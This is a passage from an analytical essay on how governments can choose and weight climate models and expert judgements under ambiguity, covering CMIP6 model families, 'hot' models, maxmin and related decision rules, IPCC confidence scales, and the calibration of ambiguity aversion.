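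Kuma (2023), in *Climate Model Code Genealogy and Its Relation to Climate Feedbacks and Sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 climate models and found 12 main families. According to a summary by the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2024), a Canadian research centre, the three largest families make up about 70 percent of CMIP6, the sixth round of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, compared with 52 percent of the fifth. Weighting the models by ancestry lowers the average climate sensitivity in CMIP6 by about 0.25°C but hardly changes it in the fifth round. The unweighted average was higher in CMIP6 mainly because of six related models from Britain's Hadley Centre family and about as many from a large American family.

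Models that share code can still give different results, however. The two largest families in CMIP6, with 17 and 14 members, have climate sensitivities spread fairly evenly around the overall average, because teams adjust even shared components differently. The six Hadley models, by contrast, are all much alike. Counting each family once would correct for real repetition in some families but discard useful variety in others. Models can also resemble each other because they are accurate, since two perfect models of the same planet would agree even if they were developed independently.

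A simple formula shows how much shared errors matter. If each of n models has an error with variance σ², and the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average's error is

(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

With twenty models and a correlation of 0.5 between their errors, the average is only as reliable as that of about two independent models. Adding more models never reduces the variance of the average's error below ρσ², the correlation multiplied by the error variance of a single model. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) criticises a statistical method that Tebaldi and co-authors published in 2005 for overlooking this limit and implying that adding models could make projections as precise as scientists liked. Tebaldi and Sansó later proposed including a term for the bias that all the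 models share.

### Models that run too hot

The panel also had to deal with outliers in CMIP6. About a fifth of the models project warming of 5°C or more when carbon dioxide doubles, according to the climate scientist Zeke Hausfather, quoted in Climate Foresight's *The "hot model" problem*. In its 2021 report, the panel stopped treating all the models' temperature projections as equally plausible. *Too Hot To Be True* (Lange, 2022) explains that the panel compared the projections with evidence from ancient climates, surface temperatures, ocean heat and models of physical processes, and judged that the hot models were probably too hot. The panel then published "assessed" warming figures, which combine the models with observations.

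In *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in Nature, Hausfather and his co-authors urged other researchers to do the same. Their Carbon Brief article, *How climate scientists should handle hot models*, acknowledges that someone who studies local floods or crop failures needs data on daily extremes or rainfall, which the assessed figures for global warming don't supply.

Other climate scientists disagreed, among them Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues (2022), in *Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models*. One reason to keep hot models is that they can overestimate global warming and still simulate rainfall well. Another is that a study of dangerous outcomes needs some simulations of a very hot world. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* recommends giving hot models less weight without rejecting them, so that every model can still contribute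 information.

Giving a doubtful model less weight instead of excluding it works for averaging but not for maxmin. Cutting a hot model's weight from 5 percent to 0.1 percent almost removes it from an average. Under maxmin over the models themselves, the hot model has the same influence as before unless the government excludes it. Weighting by ancestry doesn't help a maxmin government either, because the number of similar models doesn't affect its choice. It still has to decide whether to include the most extreme one.

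### Keeping the weights close to equal

Athanassoglou and Bosetti offer a way to limit the influence of outliers without excluding anyone. In Athanassoglou and Bosetti's method, the government starts from equal weights on N experts and considers every set of weights p_n within a distance b of that starting point. The weights must not be negative, must add up to one, and must satisfy

√( Σ (p_n − 1/N)² ) ≤ b

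The government then applies alpha-maxmin to the mixtures of the experts' distributions that these weights produce. If b is 0, the result is the equal-weight average. At its highest useful value, √((N − 1)/N), all the weight can go to a single expert. Between these extremes, b limits the combined weight of any k experts to

k/N + b × √( k(N − k)/N )

or to 1, if that is lower. With 14 experts and a b of 0.25, for example, no expert can receive more than 31 percent.

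If b is small enough that no weight reaches zero, a policy's worst expected utility has a simple form:

average − b × √( Σ (EU_n − average)² )

Maxmin within this set therefore subtracts a penalty proportional to the spread of the experts' estimates. In the example with models A and B, it selects strict action only if b, which can be at most 0.71, exceeds about 0.42. But the method doesn't correct for duplicates, because each copy counts as another expert in the equal-weight starting point.

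Athanassoglou and Bosetti applied it to European Union spending on solar energy research. In a survey in 2010 and 2011, sixteen experts gave probabilities for the cost of solar electricity in 2030 if the EU kept its spending constant, raised it by 50 percent or doubled it. The researchers used an economic model to turn each possible cost into a benefit for Europe, then subtracted the cost of the research. The table gives the expected net benefit in billions of dollars:

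| Research spending | Equal weights | Worst case, any weights | Best case, any weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current level | 1.4 | −3.7 | 22.7 |
| 50% more | 7.8 | −5.5 | 33.3 |
| Double | 20 | −7.4 | 70.9 |

The worst case in each row is the cost of the research, because at every level of spending at least one expert expects no benefit. Doubling the budget is the best option for most combinations of b and α, and raising it by 50 percent is never the best. Even if the government allows any weights, doubling is still best on the table's figures unless α is above about 0.93.

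This result holds for many but not all subsets of the experts. If the government consults only experts 4, 6 and 9, raising spending by 50 percent is usually best and doubling it is never best.

Athanassoglou and Bosetti also warn that their method can mislead. Suppose one expert says the water in a container is freezing, the other says it is boiling, and one of them must be right. With a small b, they write, the government would consider only distributions in which the water is tepid. In such cases, they recommend using the largest b or another method.

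An equal mixture of the two distributions gives a 50 percent chance of freezing water and a 50 percent chance of boiling water, rather than tepid water, so a government that calculates expected utility would still keep its hand out. It would make the mistake they describe if it averaged the temperatures. But a small b does rule out the possibility that either expert is completely right. A government choosing between protection against cold and protection against heat would then see each as a roughly even gamble, although one of the two is certain to fail.

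### Letting the evidence exclude models

A government can also use data to decide which models to keep. A model's likelihood is the probability that it gives to the data that people have actually observed. The government could admit model m only if its likelihood is at least some fraction c of the best model's:

L_m ≥ c × max over n of L_n

Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a flood at 20 percent and another puts it at 40 percent. Over ten years there is one flood. The first expert gave this a probability of about 27 percent and the second about 4 percent, a ratio of 0.15. With the cutoff c at 0.1, both experts stay in the set. If there is also one flood in the next ten years, the ratio falls to about 0.02 and the government drops the second expert.

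This test requires no second-order weights, and copying a model doesn't change its likelihood. The government still has to choose c, and lower values admit more models, which produces nested sets like those in the next section. More seriously, the test can separate only models that made different predictions about the data. A record of small temperature changes, for example, would hardly distinguish the standard damage function from Weitzman's. The test is also relative, so the best-fitting model always passes, even if every model fits the data badly.

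### When every model may be wrong

The methods so far assume that the right model is in the set, or at least don't allow for the possibility that it isn't. Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, drop this assumption. They call the models that have a scientific rationale *structured* models. The decision-maker also considers every other probability distribution, as an *unstructured* model, but gives it less influence the further it is from the nearest structured one. In the most convenient version of their rule, a policy's score is

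V = min over q in Q of { min over p of [ EU_p + λ × R(p‖q) ] }

where Q is the set of structured models, p is any distribution, and R is the relative entropy, which measured the distance between weights in the multiplier criterion described earlier. There an adversary shifted the weights between models. Here the adversary can also change the probabilities inside a model, at a price λ. A low λ means a strong fear that the models are wrong. As λ rises without limit, the adversary can no longer change anything inside the models, and the rule becomes maxmin over Q. A maxmin government is therefore cautious about which of its models is right, but trusts completely that one of them is.

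The inner minimum has a solution that uses only the structured models:

V = min over q in Q of { −λ × ln E_q[exp(−u/λ)] }

The two emissions caps from the first section show the effect. The strict cap is always worth 70, and the loose cap is worth 100 or 0, depending on climate sensitivity. Suppose the government consults only the expert who puts the chance of high sensitivity at 20 percent:

| λ | Loose cap | Strict cap |
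|---|---|---|
| No limit (the expert is right) | 80 | 70 |
| 100 | 70.5 | 70 |
| 50 | 58.8 | 70 |

With λ at 100, the government acts as though the chance of high sensitivity were about 40 percent. With λ at 50, it switches to the strict cap, even though the set contains only one model and so no disagreement between experts. Changing the probabilities cannot make the strict cap worse, because its result is the same in every state.

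Membership in the set still matters when the decision rule accounts for fear of misspecification. With λ at 100, admitting the expert who says 40 percent lowers the loose cap from 70.5 to 47.7. The rule also puts an infinite penalty on any distribution that allows an event with zero probability under all the structured models. A government that uses it therefore has no protection against an outcome that every expert has ruled out or failed to imagine.

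Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues take the set of structured models as given and do not explain how to choose it. Their example is the set of climate models that a policymaker considers. In an interview with Orlando in *When Models Are Wrong*, Cerreia-Vioglio says that nobody would use the unstructured models to forecast anything, but that they show how sensitive a decision is to hidden errors in the structured ones.

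The minimum over Q comes from an axiom called caution, which requires the decision-maker to take a sure outcome over an uncertain policy unless the policy is at least as good under every structured model, after allowing for misspecification. Without this axiom, a government can average over the models, as in the smooth rule, and still fear that each is wrong. If no model is right, a second-order weight cannot be the probability that a model is right, so Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues interpret it as the probability that the model is the best available approximation to the truth.

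This removes the awkward assumption, discussed earlier, that exactly one expert is right. It also suggests that if a second copy of a model is published, the two copies should share the original weight, because they are equally good approximations.

### Who decides, and by what test?

Someone still has to list the candidates. Past accuracy is the best test where forecasts have already come due, and the panel could use it, along with other evidence, to judge the hot models. It helps much less with damage at 5°C of warming or the collapse of the Atlantic circulation, because there are no comparable forecasts to check. Consistency is a weaker test, but it works for any subject. Athanassoglou and Bosetti asked their sixteen experts to correct inconsistent answers, then left out two whose answers broke the laws of probability. Allowing corrections first seems right, because a slip in a questionnaire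 is little evidence of whether someone understands solar technology.

A maxmin government also needs some positive evidence for a model before admitting it. If being conceivable were enough, whoever imagined the worst world could determine the policy. But the government should not demand stronger evidence for a model just because its results are unusual. That would favour the consensus, even where the consensus comes partly from shared code. The case against the hot models was better because it used evidence from ancient climates and measured temperatures, not merely their distance from the other models.

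Independence among models or experts matters mostly when a rule averages over them. If a hundred economists use nearly the same model, a government could count them as a hundred experts or as one camp. Counting camps stops the largest from dominating, but gives its members a reason to split into several camps. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium describes one scheme that avoids this by giving the oldest models equal weights and dividing each weight among the model's descendants, so a group that splits in two also splits its weight. The scheme is harder to apply to expert camps, because they have no code from which to trace descent.

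The people who choose the models can often predict which policy will result, so they may be tempted to choose models that support the policy they want. Officials can reduce this temptation by fixing the admission test before they calculate anything, and by applying the same test to optimistic and pessimistic models. They can also publish what the result would be without each disputed model. If the United States had done this when it averaged three climate models in 2010, readers would have learned that leaving out FUND raised the central carbon price from $21 to $29.

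A Bayesian can object that choosing which models to admit brings back the weights that maxmin was meant to avoid. Excluding a model gives it a weight of zero, while admitting it to a maxmin set allows it a weight of up to one. A government that cannot say whether a model deserves a weight of 2 percent or 5 percent may find it no easier to decide whether the model belongs in the set, and a mistake about membership can do more harm. In the example at the start of this section, giving model C a weight of 1 percent lowers the average score of moderate action by less than a point, but admitting C to the maxmin set changes the policy.

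The objection is correct that a government can't avoid judging how credible the models are, but a rough judgement may be enough. In the example with models A and B, averaging recommends moderate action for any weight on B between 0.2 and 0.8, so people who disagree widely about the weight can still agree on the policy. Athanassoglou and Bosetti suggest that readers who reject ambiguity aversion can use their method as a sensitivity analysis, starting with equal weights and increasing b to see whether the recommendation changes. Nobody needs to settle the weights unless it does. In that case, the government should find out which experts are responsible for the change and examine their reasons, beginning with experts 4, 6 and 9 in the solar study.

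## How can stated confidence levels guide a decision?

A government could use a narrow set of models when little is at stake and a wider one when a mistake would be disastrous. To do so, it needs to know which probabilities scientists hold firmly and which only tentatively. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes such judgements.

### The panel's two scales

The panel rates many of its findings for likelihood and confidence. Likelihood here means probability, and each term stands for a range: "likely" means at least 66 percent, "very likely" at least 90 percent, "very unlikely" at most 10 percent and "extremely unlikely" at most 5 percent. Confidence is a judgment of how good the evidence is and how far scientists agree, not a probability, and it has five levels, from very low to very high.

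Mastrandrea, Mach and colleagues (2011), in *The IPCC AR5 guidance note on consistent treatment of uncertainties*, advise authors to judge the evidence and agreement first, then choose a confidence level, and only then decide whether the evidence supports a probability. If authors publish a probability without a confidence level, readers should assume that confidence is high or very high.

In 2013 the panel made three statements about climate sensitivity:

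- It is likely between 1.5 and 4.5°C (high confidence).
- It is extremely unlikely to be below 1°C (high confidence).
- It is very unlikely to be above 6°C (medium confidence).

In its 2021 report, the panel narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C. It gave 2–5°C as the very likely range, but had only medium confidence in the 5°C limit.

The relation between the scales is unclear. The panel had high confidence that sensitivity has at least a 66 percent chance of being between 1.5 and 4.5°C. It follows that sensitivity has at most a 34 percent chance of being above 6°C, and this conclusion should carry high confidence too. But the panel had only medium confidence in its own statement that the chance of a value above 6°C is below 10 percent. The two confidence levels conflict if confidence applies to a range of temperatures, but not if it applies to a claim about probability, because someone can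 be surer that a probability is below 34 percent than that it is below 10 percent.

### Hill's confidence model

Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, take the second view and connect it to a decision model that Brian Hill published in 2013. Hill starts from the idea that people reasonably want better evidence for more important decisions. Someone might ride a bus without a ticket on a rough guess that inspectors are rare, but nobody should build a nuclear plant near a town on an equally rough guess about accidents. Expected utility and maxmin can't express this difference, because both rules rank the options in the same order even if every utility in the decision becomes 100,000 times larger.

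Hill's model works in four steps:

1. The decision-maker arranges probability distributions in nested sets, one for each confidence level. The smallest set contains the best estimates, and each larger set adds less plausible distributions. The decision-maker holds a claim with high confidence if it is true of every distribution in the high-confidence set.
2. The decision-maker judges the stakes, s, from the utilities of the possible outcomes.
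3. A cautiousness function, D, translates the stakes into a required level of confidence. Higher stakes never require less confidence.
4. The decision-maker applies a rule for ambiguity to the set at that level. With maxmin, the score is

V(policy) = min over P in L_D(s) of EU_P(policy)

where L_D(s) is the set for the required level. If there is only one set, this is ordinary maxmin, and if that set contains only one distribution, it is expected utility.

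The model needs only the order of the confidence levels, which suits the panel's scale. The panel can say that it has more confidence in one claim than in another, but not how much more. The smooth rule needs a numerical weight for each distribution, which the panel's reports don't supply. With an exponential φ, the smooth rule also becomes more cautious as all the utilities grow.

Bradley and colleagues see another advantage of Hill's model for public policy, which is that, unlike maxmin, it separates what the government knows from how cautious it is. Scientists can therefore supply the nested sets, while the government judges the stakes and decides how cautious to be.

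### From findings to sets

To build the sets, Bradley and colleagues start with the distributions that satisfy every finding on the subject, whatever its confidence level. For each higher level, they drop the findings below that level and include every distribution that satisfies the rest. For the 2013 report, distributions in the medium-confidence set must satisfy all three statements about sensitivity, while those in the high-confidence set need to satisfy only the first two.

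An example with five curves illustrates this. The medium-confidence set contains two of the curves, and the high-confidence set contains all five. The chance of a climate sensitivity above 6°C is at most about 10 percent in the smaller set and 20 percent in the larger one. The 20 percent figure comes from the example's choice of curves, not from the panel, whose published statements would allow other high-confidence sets in which the chance could be as high as 34 percent.

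Their model also has a consequence that some may find implausible. If a government has high confidence in each of two claims about probability, it must have high confidence that both are true, because every distribution in the set satisfies both. Likewise, it must have high confidence that a hundred such claims are all true, although a mistake somewhere among the hundred is much more likely than a mistake in any particular one.

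### A small decision and a large one

Suppose a town can spend $15,000 on drains that would prevent $100,000 of damage if climate sensitivity is above 6°C, and would otherwise make no difference. A national government can spend $15 billion on sea defences that would prevent $100 billion of damage in the same case. If utility is proportional to money, so that risk aversion plays no role, both projects are worthwhile when the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C exceeds 15 percent.

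The town requires medium confidence, and the national government requires high confidence. Using only the limits that follow from the 2013 statements, maxmin gives these results:

| | Town | National government |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of sensitivity above 6°C | 0 to 10% | 0 to 34% |
| Highest expected damage without the project | $10,000 | $34 billion |
| Cost of the project | $15,000 | $15 billion |
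| Choice | Don't build | Build |

The national government would also build with the 20 percent limit from the illustrative curves. If the sea defences cost $25 billion, however, it would build with a limit of 34 percent but not 20 percent, so the panel's statements alone would not determine the choice.

The 2021 report does not change either choice, because its statements imply the same limits for values above 6°C. If the damage begins at 5°C, however, it changes the town's choice. The 2013 statements allow a chance of up to 34 percent above 5°C at both confidence levels, so both projects would go ahead. The 2021 statements lower the limit to 10 percent at medium confidence but leave it at 34 percent at high confidence, so the town would drop its project and the national government would still build.

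If the national government insisted on very high confidence, it could not use the 2013 statements, because the panel made none about sensitivity at that level. The government would then have to allow for any chance of damage from 0 to 100 percent, and under maxmin it would pay for any defences costing less than $100 billion. This is a serious weakness, because a cautious government would want very high confidence for its most important decisions.

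Bradley and colleagues recommend that the panel report on the same outcome at more than one confidence level, and they had found no case where it did so. Authors who report at only one level may seem to suggest how cautious the reader should be, which is a value judgement. Ideally, policymakers would say at the start of each assessment which levels they need.

### Who fixes the stakes?

An individual can judge the stakes from her own preferences, but climate policy affects people in many countries and generations, who may disagree about how bad an outcome is and how much evidence to require. Bradley and colleagues say both judgements should reflect the interests and attitudes of the people affected, though they acknowledge that this is difficult. Hill's model also allows different measures of the stakes, such as the worst possible outcome.

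The stakes also depend on what counts as one decision. Suppose a million towns each consider the $15,000 drains. If the projects are assessed separately, each has low stakes and none goes ahead, but if they are assessed as one national programme costing $15 billion, the stakes are high and all go ahead. An official could influence the result by splitting or combining projects. A sensible safeguard is to assess projects together if the same uncertainty affects all of them. The towns share one climate sensitivity and would all suffer the damage together, so a national government should treat their projects as one decision.

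### Pricing hurricane insurance

*Making confident decisions with model ensembles* (Roussos, Bradley and Frigg, 2021) applies Hill's model to insurers that cover US hurricane damage. The modelling firm Risk Management Solutions uses thirteen models to forecast how often hurricanes will reach land. Some treat the quiet period of the 1970s and 1980s as part of a natural cycle that may return. Others attribute it to particles in the atmosphere, mainly from volcanoes, and so predict more hurricanes.

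The firm gives insurers an average weighted by how well each model reproduces past hurricanes. Roussos and colleagues object that there are at most 120 years of usable data, while British regulators want insurers to be able to survive all but a once-in-200-years loss. Analysts can also choose among many scoring methods, which may favour different models. Insurers told Roussos and colleagues that they distrust the average and sometimes multiply it by a safety factor.

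Their worked example has ten invented models, which put the yearly chance of a hurricane in Fort Lauderdale between 0.61 and 0.92 percent. An insurer sells one contract that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes, and must hold $100,000 of capital at a cost of 5 percent a year. With a probability p, its minimum price is

$5,000 + p × $100,000

The insurer builds nested ranges by starting with the best-scoring model and adding the others in order. The first four models give low confidence, the first five give medium confidence, and it takes nine for high confidence. The insurer judges its stakes to be 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, because a hurricane could ruin the company but the contract puts nobody's life at risk. At its level of cautiousness, this requires medium confidence. Maxmin then uses the highest probability in the range:

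| Method | Probability | Minimum price |
|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 0.70% | $5,700 |
| Weighted average | 0.72% | $5,720 |
| Medium confidence | 0.76% | $5,760 |
| High confidence | 0.91% | $5,910 |
| Average, doubled for safety | 1.44% | $6,440 |

Roussos and colleagues give the prices for medium confidence and the two averages, and the other two prices follow from the same formula. At low confidence, the insurer needs only the best model's estimate, because every range within a confidence level counts as equally good and the insurer uses the narrowest. The low-confidence price is therefore below the averaging price.

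They are too quick to describe the gap between $5,760 and $6,440 as the cost of unjustified caution. The doubled figure is higher than any of the ten models gives, so an insurer that doubles the average may fear that all the models are wrong. Ranges built only from the models' results cannot reflect this fear. The doubling is arbitrary, but the fear may be reasonable when there are so few data.

The example also assumes that the scoring method has reliably identified the best model, which Roussos and colleagues doubt for real hurricane models. If there is a best model but no reliable ranking of the rest, they suggest adding models according to how close their results are to the best one's. If no central estimate is defensible, the insurer has to use the full range of results for every decision, whatever the stakes.

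### The dispute over the proposal

In 2018 Helgeson, Bradley and Hill proposed using nested sets of probabilities to clarify the IPCC's scales. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a published comment on the proposal, advises the panel against adopting it. The critic mainly asks what those probabilities represent.

The probabilities could be objective chances, in which case confidence measures how sure the authors are that the set contains the right distribution. The critic considers this interpretation coherent but unsuitable for climate science, because the published curves mostly reflect ignorance rather than randomness.

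Alternatively, the probabilities could be degrees of belief that the authors might hold after considering all the evidence. The critic's practical objection is that scientists have rarely combined all the evidence into one distribution, even for sensitivity, which is much better studied than, for example, monsoon rainfall. The objection in principle is that nobody has a justified method for ranking distributions that are all consistent with the same evidence. The critic adds that confidence can't then measure the weight of evidence, as the 2018 proposal says it does, because every set rests on the same evidence. If authors instead used more evidence at each higher confidence level, they would have to recalculate the distributions, and the new set might not contain the old one.

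The critic also considers sorting the published curves. Many of them use only part of the evidence, so they don't represent anyone's overall belief, and scientists should combine them rather than rank them. Suppose a low climate sensitivity starts with a 50 percent chance, and either of two independent studies alone would reduce that to 10 percent. Together, the studies make the odds 1 to 81, a probability of about 1 percent. A range taken from the two published results would still give 10 percent.

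Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025), in *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, reply that the critic has misunderstood the proposal. They defend trading precision for confidence, and attribute the opposition to an "overzealous Bayesianism" that does not suit the panel's work. They also say that the proposal does not commit the panel to any particular procedure for producing confidence judgements, and that the panel, contrary to the critic's claim, used a version of the disputed procedure in its Sixth Assessment Report.

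The second reply largely answers the objection about published curves, because authors can first combine the evidence and then state a narrow range with medium confidence and a wider one with high confidence, without sorting the curves. It also weakens the practical objection, since authors don't need to write down a complete family of distributions.

The objection about ranking is harder to answer. A strict Bayesian would combine all the evidence into one distribution, which gives a single probability for a climate sensitivity above 6°C and leaves no trade-off between confidence and precision. Scientists who doubt their own assumptions can reasonably give a range of probabilities instead, and be more confident in a wider range. But they still need a common standard for how sure "high confidence" is. Bradley and colleagues themselves called developing such a scale a major challenge in 2017.

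### Do the panel's terms mean the same thing everywhere?

Dethier (2023), in *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports*, shows that the IPCC's likelihoods come from different kinds of statistics. The climate sensitivity estimates in the 2013 report are Bayesian, so they give the probability of a hypothesis given the evidence and starting assumptions. The same report says that greenhouse gases likely caused between 0.5 and 1.3°C of warming from 1951 to 2010, a range based on classical confidence intervals, which describe how often a method would capture the true value over many repetitions.

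The panel sometimes combines Bayesian and classical estimates. For human-caused warming in 2010–2019, a Bayesian study gave 0.89 to 1.17°C and a classical study gave 0.92 to 1.30°C. The panel combined these with a third study into a "likely" range of 0.8 to 1.3°C. Dethier concludes that a likelihood in these reports is only a score for how well a hypothesis fits the evidence, according to the best method available. He warns against putting such scores into a decision calculation "except with extreme care". To use Hill's model, someone therefore has to judge whether a published range can serve as a range of probabilities. That use is easier to justify for the 2013 sensitivity estimates than for the figures on past warming.

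Authors also express doubts about their methods in different ways. The studies behind the range of 0.5 to 1.3°C gave it 90 percent, which would count as "very likely", but the panel called it "likely" to allow for remaining uncertainty. It could have kept "very likely" and lowered its confidence instead. In Hill's model, the two choices have different effects:

| Wording | Chance of a value outside the range, medium confidence | High confidence |
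|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | At most 34% | At most 34% |
| Very likely, medium confidence | At most 10% | No limit |

The first wording makes small decisions more cautious, while the second provides no usable information for large ones. Two teams with the same evidence and doubts could therefore lead a government to different policies.

The panel's authors have not used the scales consistently enough to rule this out. Mastrandrea and colleagues report that in the 2007 assessment, the working groups on climate science and on impacts sometimes interpreted the scales differently, and the group on reducing emissions used only the terms for evidence and agreement. The panel wrote its 2010 guidance partly to correct this, but Dethier cites later studies that still found substantial differences between author teams. He suggests that authors lower the likelihood if they are fairly sure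 that a neglected source of error would weaken the finding, and lower their confidence if they don't know whether the error would weaken or strengthen it.

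## How much ambiguity aversion should a public decision use?

In Hill's model, the government decides how cautious to be. The same is true of the other rules, since someone has to choose α for alpha-maxmin or the function φ for the smooth rule. Economists have mostly based these choices on laboratory bets or asset prices, or have tried several values.

### Where the numbers come from

The coefficient of 10 that Millner and colleagues treat as typical of an ambiguity-averse government comes from Gollier and Gierlinger. They started from laboratory evidence that people will give up about 10 percent of a bet's expected value to avoid unknown odds. They then calculated the coefficient that would produce this premium for a bet with two possible payoffs, treating every probability of winning as equally likely. With risk aversion at 2, the coefficient was roughly 5 to 10. Ju and Miao arrived at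 a similar figure, 8.864, from returns on financial assets. Millner and colleagues still call the calibration "by no means the last word".

Other studies use much larger values. Jensen and Traeger present results for 20 and 80 and describe the aversion they assume as moderately strong. Lemoine and Traeger go up to 100, which they call extreme, and van der Ploeg and Rezai use 800.

### Why the coefficients do not transfer

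Laboratory evidence of a 10 percent premium can support a coefficient of ambiguity aversion of 10 or of several hundred, depending on whether the analyst treats the prize as large or small relative to everything else the person consumes. Suppose a bet will either double someone's consumption or leave it unchanged, with every probability of winning equally likely. With Millner and colleagues' functions and risk aversion at 2, a coefficient of 10 gives a premium of about 10 percent of expected consumption, in line with Gollier and Gierlinger's figure. Now suppose that someone who consumes $10,000 can win $100. With the same coefficient, this person would give up only about 40 cents to avoid the ambiguity, less than 1 percent of the bet's expected value of $50. A 10 percent premium would require a coefficient of about 120, or about 600 if the prize were $20.

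The choice of zero point for utility can also affect the decision. Adding 1,000 to every utility doesn't change how expected utility ranks policies, but it can change the ranking under the smooth rule with a power function for φ. In the first worked example, moderate action was worth 90 or 60 and strict action 70 or 65, depending on the model. With equal weights and a coefficient of 10, the smooth rule selects strict action, by 67.0 to 64.6. Adding 1,000 to every utility changes the selection to moderate action, by 1,074 to 1,067. An exponential φ avoids this problem, but its results depend on the unit of utility.

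A coefficient therefore can't be moved from one climate model to another unless both measure utility in the same way. Its effect also depends on risk aversion. For a one-period bet on consumption, a coefficient of ξ combined with risk aversion of η produces an aversion to uncertainty between models of

η + ξ|1 − η|

on the scale that economists use for risk aversion. With ξ at 10, this is 2.1 if η is 1.1, 12 if η is 2, and 23 if η is 3.

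A government could avoid much of this confusion by saying how it would value a reference policy, such as one worth 100 under one model and 0 under another, with equal weights on the two models. A government with a 10 percent premium values this policy at 45 instead of 50, which corresponds to a θ of about 0.004 for an exponential φ. In the first worked example, strict action became better than moderate action only when θ reached 0.086. A government with that θ would value the reference policy at just 8. Someone who finds this absurdly low has a reason to prefer moderate action, without having to judge θ directly.

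### What people choose when the odds are unknown

Most experiments on ambiguity use students, but Berger and Bosetti (2020), in *Are Policymakers Ambiguity Averse?*, interviewed 80 participants from 49 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference. Forty-three were climate negotiators, and most of the others worked for non-governmental organisations or in research. They compared a bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls with bets on three other urns:

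- an urn that is all red or all black, depending on a coin toss;
- an urn that one expert says is all red and another says is all black;
- an urn with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions.

Participants chose which colour to bet on and could say they were indifferent between two urns. A correct bet paid €50, but only one participant in fifty played for real money. Someone who follows expected utility and has no reason to favour either colour should be indifferent throughout.

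The policymakers were generally averse to ambiguity. Berger and Bosetti conclude that this aversion does not necessarily come from an inability to combine probabilities. Quantitative skill and country of origin affected how participants treated the coin-toss urn but not their attitude to ambiguity. A second experiment with 189 students at Bocconi University supported the main findings.

These choices show the direction of people's preferences but not their strength, so they do not provide a coefficient of ambiguity aversion. They also concern a small personal prize, and Berger and Bosetti acknowledge that the design is far from the decisions policymakers face. The students in the experiment by Aydogan and colleagues would give up 8.4 percent of the expected payoff to avoid model ambiguity, which is close to the 10 percent that Gollier and Gierlinger used.

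There is also some evidence on the shape of φ. Berger and Bosetti (2016), in *Ellsberg Re-revisited*, found that absolute ambiguity aversion falls as people become better off, while relative ambiguity aversion stays constant, and *Characterizing ambiguity attitudes using model uncertainty* reports the same pattern. These findings favour the power functions in Millner and colleagues' study over the exponential, but a power function still needs a zero point for utility.

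The most detailed evidence on α comes from *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026), which reanalyses an older experiment. In it, 154 people each divided a budget among three assets 50 times, at prices that changed each round. Each asset paid out in one of three states. One state had a known probability of one third, and the other two shared the remaining two thirds in an unknown proportion. People who dislike ambiguity can protect themselves by buying similar amounts of the two assets with unknown odds.

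If the set contains every possible division of the two-thirds probability between the two uncertain states, an α of one half gives the same choices as expected utility with equal probabilities. The best-fitting α averaged slightly above one half and was below 0.65 for nearly all subjects. With an α of 0.55, a person acts as if the worse of the two uncertain states had a probability of about 37 percent instead of 33. Values near 1, which correspond to maxmin, fitted badly on average.

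Individual subjects differed widely from these averages. Alpha-maxmin better described 43 percent of them, while a rule that uses a single probability for each state, though not necessarily expected utility, better described 45 percent. Both described the rest equally well. Dembo and colleagues did not test the smooth rule, partly because one can infer only the product of the ambiguity coefficient and the scale of utility from choices of this kind.

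### Alpha and the size of the set

An α of 0.55 also means little without the set that goes with it because, as noted earlier, a moderate α with a wide set can lead to the same choices as maxmin with a narrower one. If the set gives the worse of two uncertain states a probability between 50 − h and 50 + h percent, alpha-maxmin treats that state as if its probability were

50 + (2α − 1)h percent

In Dembo and colleagues' experiment, a person with an α of 0.55 and a set of probabilities from 0 to 100 percent acts as if the worse of the two uncertain states had a probability of 55 percent, given that one of them occurs. A maxmin decision-maker, with an α of 1 and a set from 45 to 55 percent, acts the same way.

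This is a practical problem when a government borrows α from an experiment and takes its set from published climate models. If it used an α of 1 with the whole published range, it would be far more pessimistic than the people it meant to copy. To borrow α, it would have to assume that the experiment's subjects took every possible division of the odds as seriously as it takes every climate model in its set.

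### Whose attitude should count?

Even a perfect measurement of people's ambiguity aversion would not settle how much a public decision should use. One reason to use the level citizens show is that they bear the consequences of the decision. Governments already use people's willingness to pay to value safety and clean air, and ignoring their dislike of unknown odds would replace their preferences with the government's own. But an average α would misdescribe the many people who seem to act on a single probability. People may also not want their government to apply their attitude to a €20 bet to climate policy.

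An adviser could use the officials' attitudes instead, since officials make the decision and are accountable for it. Berger and Bosetti think that knowing these attitudes helps predict policymakers' behaviour, for example in emissions negotiations. That is a good reason to measure the attitudes but a weak reason to build them into policy. If a new minister disliked ambiguity less than the last one, the carbon price would fall even if neither the science nor the public's interests had changed. Officials may also fear blame for trusting the wrong expert, which would harm them but not the public.

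A government could also copy neither group and choose a degree of aversion as it might choose a discount rate, by openly debating what it owes to the people affected. This suits climate policy because nobody can measure the attitudes of people who are not yet born. The government might conclude that the right degree is zero, a position the next section considers.

If a government does copy its citizens, it has to combine their different beliefs as well as their different tastes. Suppose that a dam would make Ann gain 10 units of utility if the climate becomes wetter and lose 20 if it becomes drier, while Bob would lose 20 if it becomes wetter and gain 10 if it becomes drier. Ann puts the chance of a wetter climate at 80 percent and Bob puts it at 20 percent, so each expects to gain 4 units. They both support the dam only because they disagree about the climate, and it would give them a combined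 loss of 10 units in either case.

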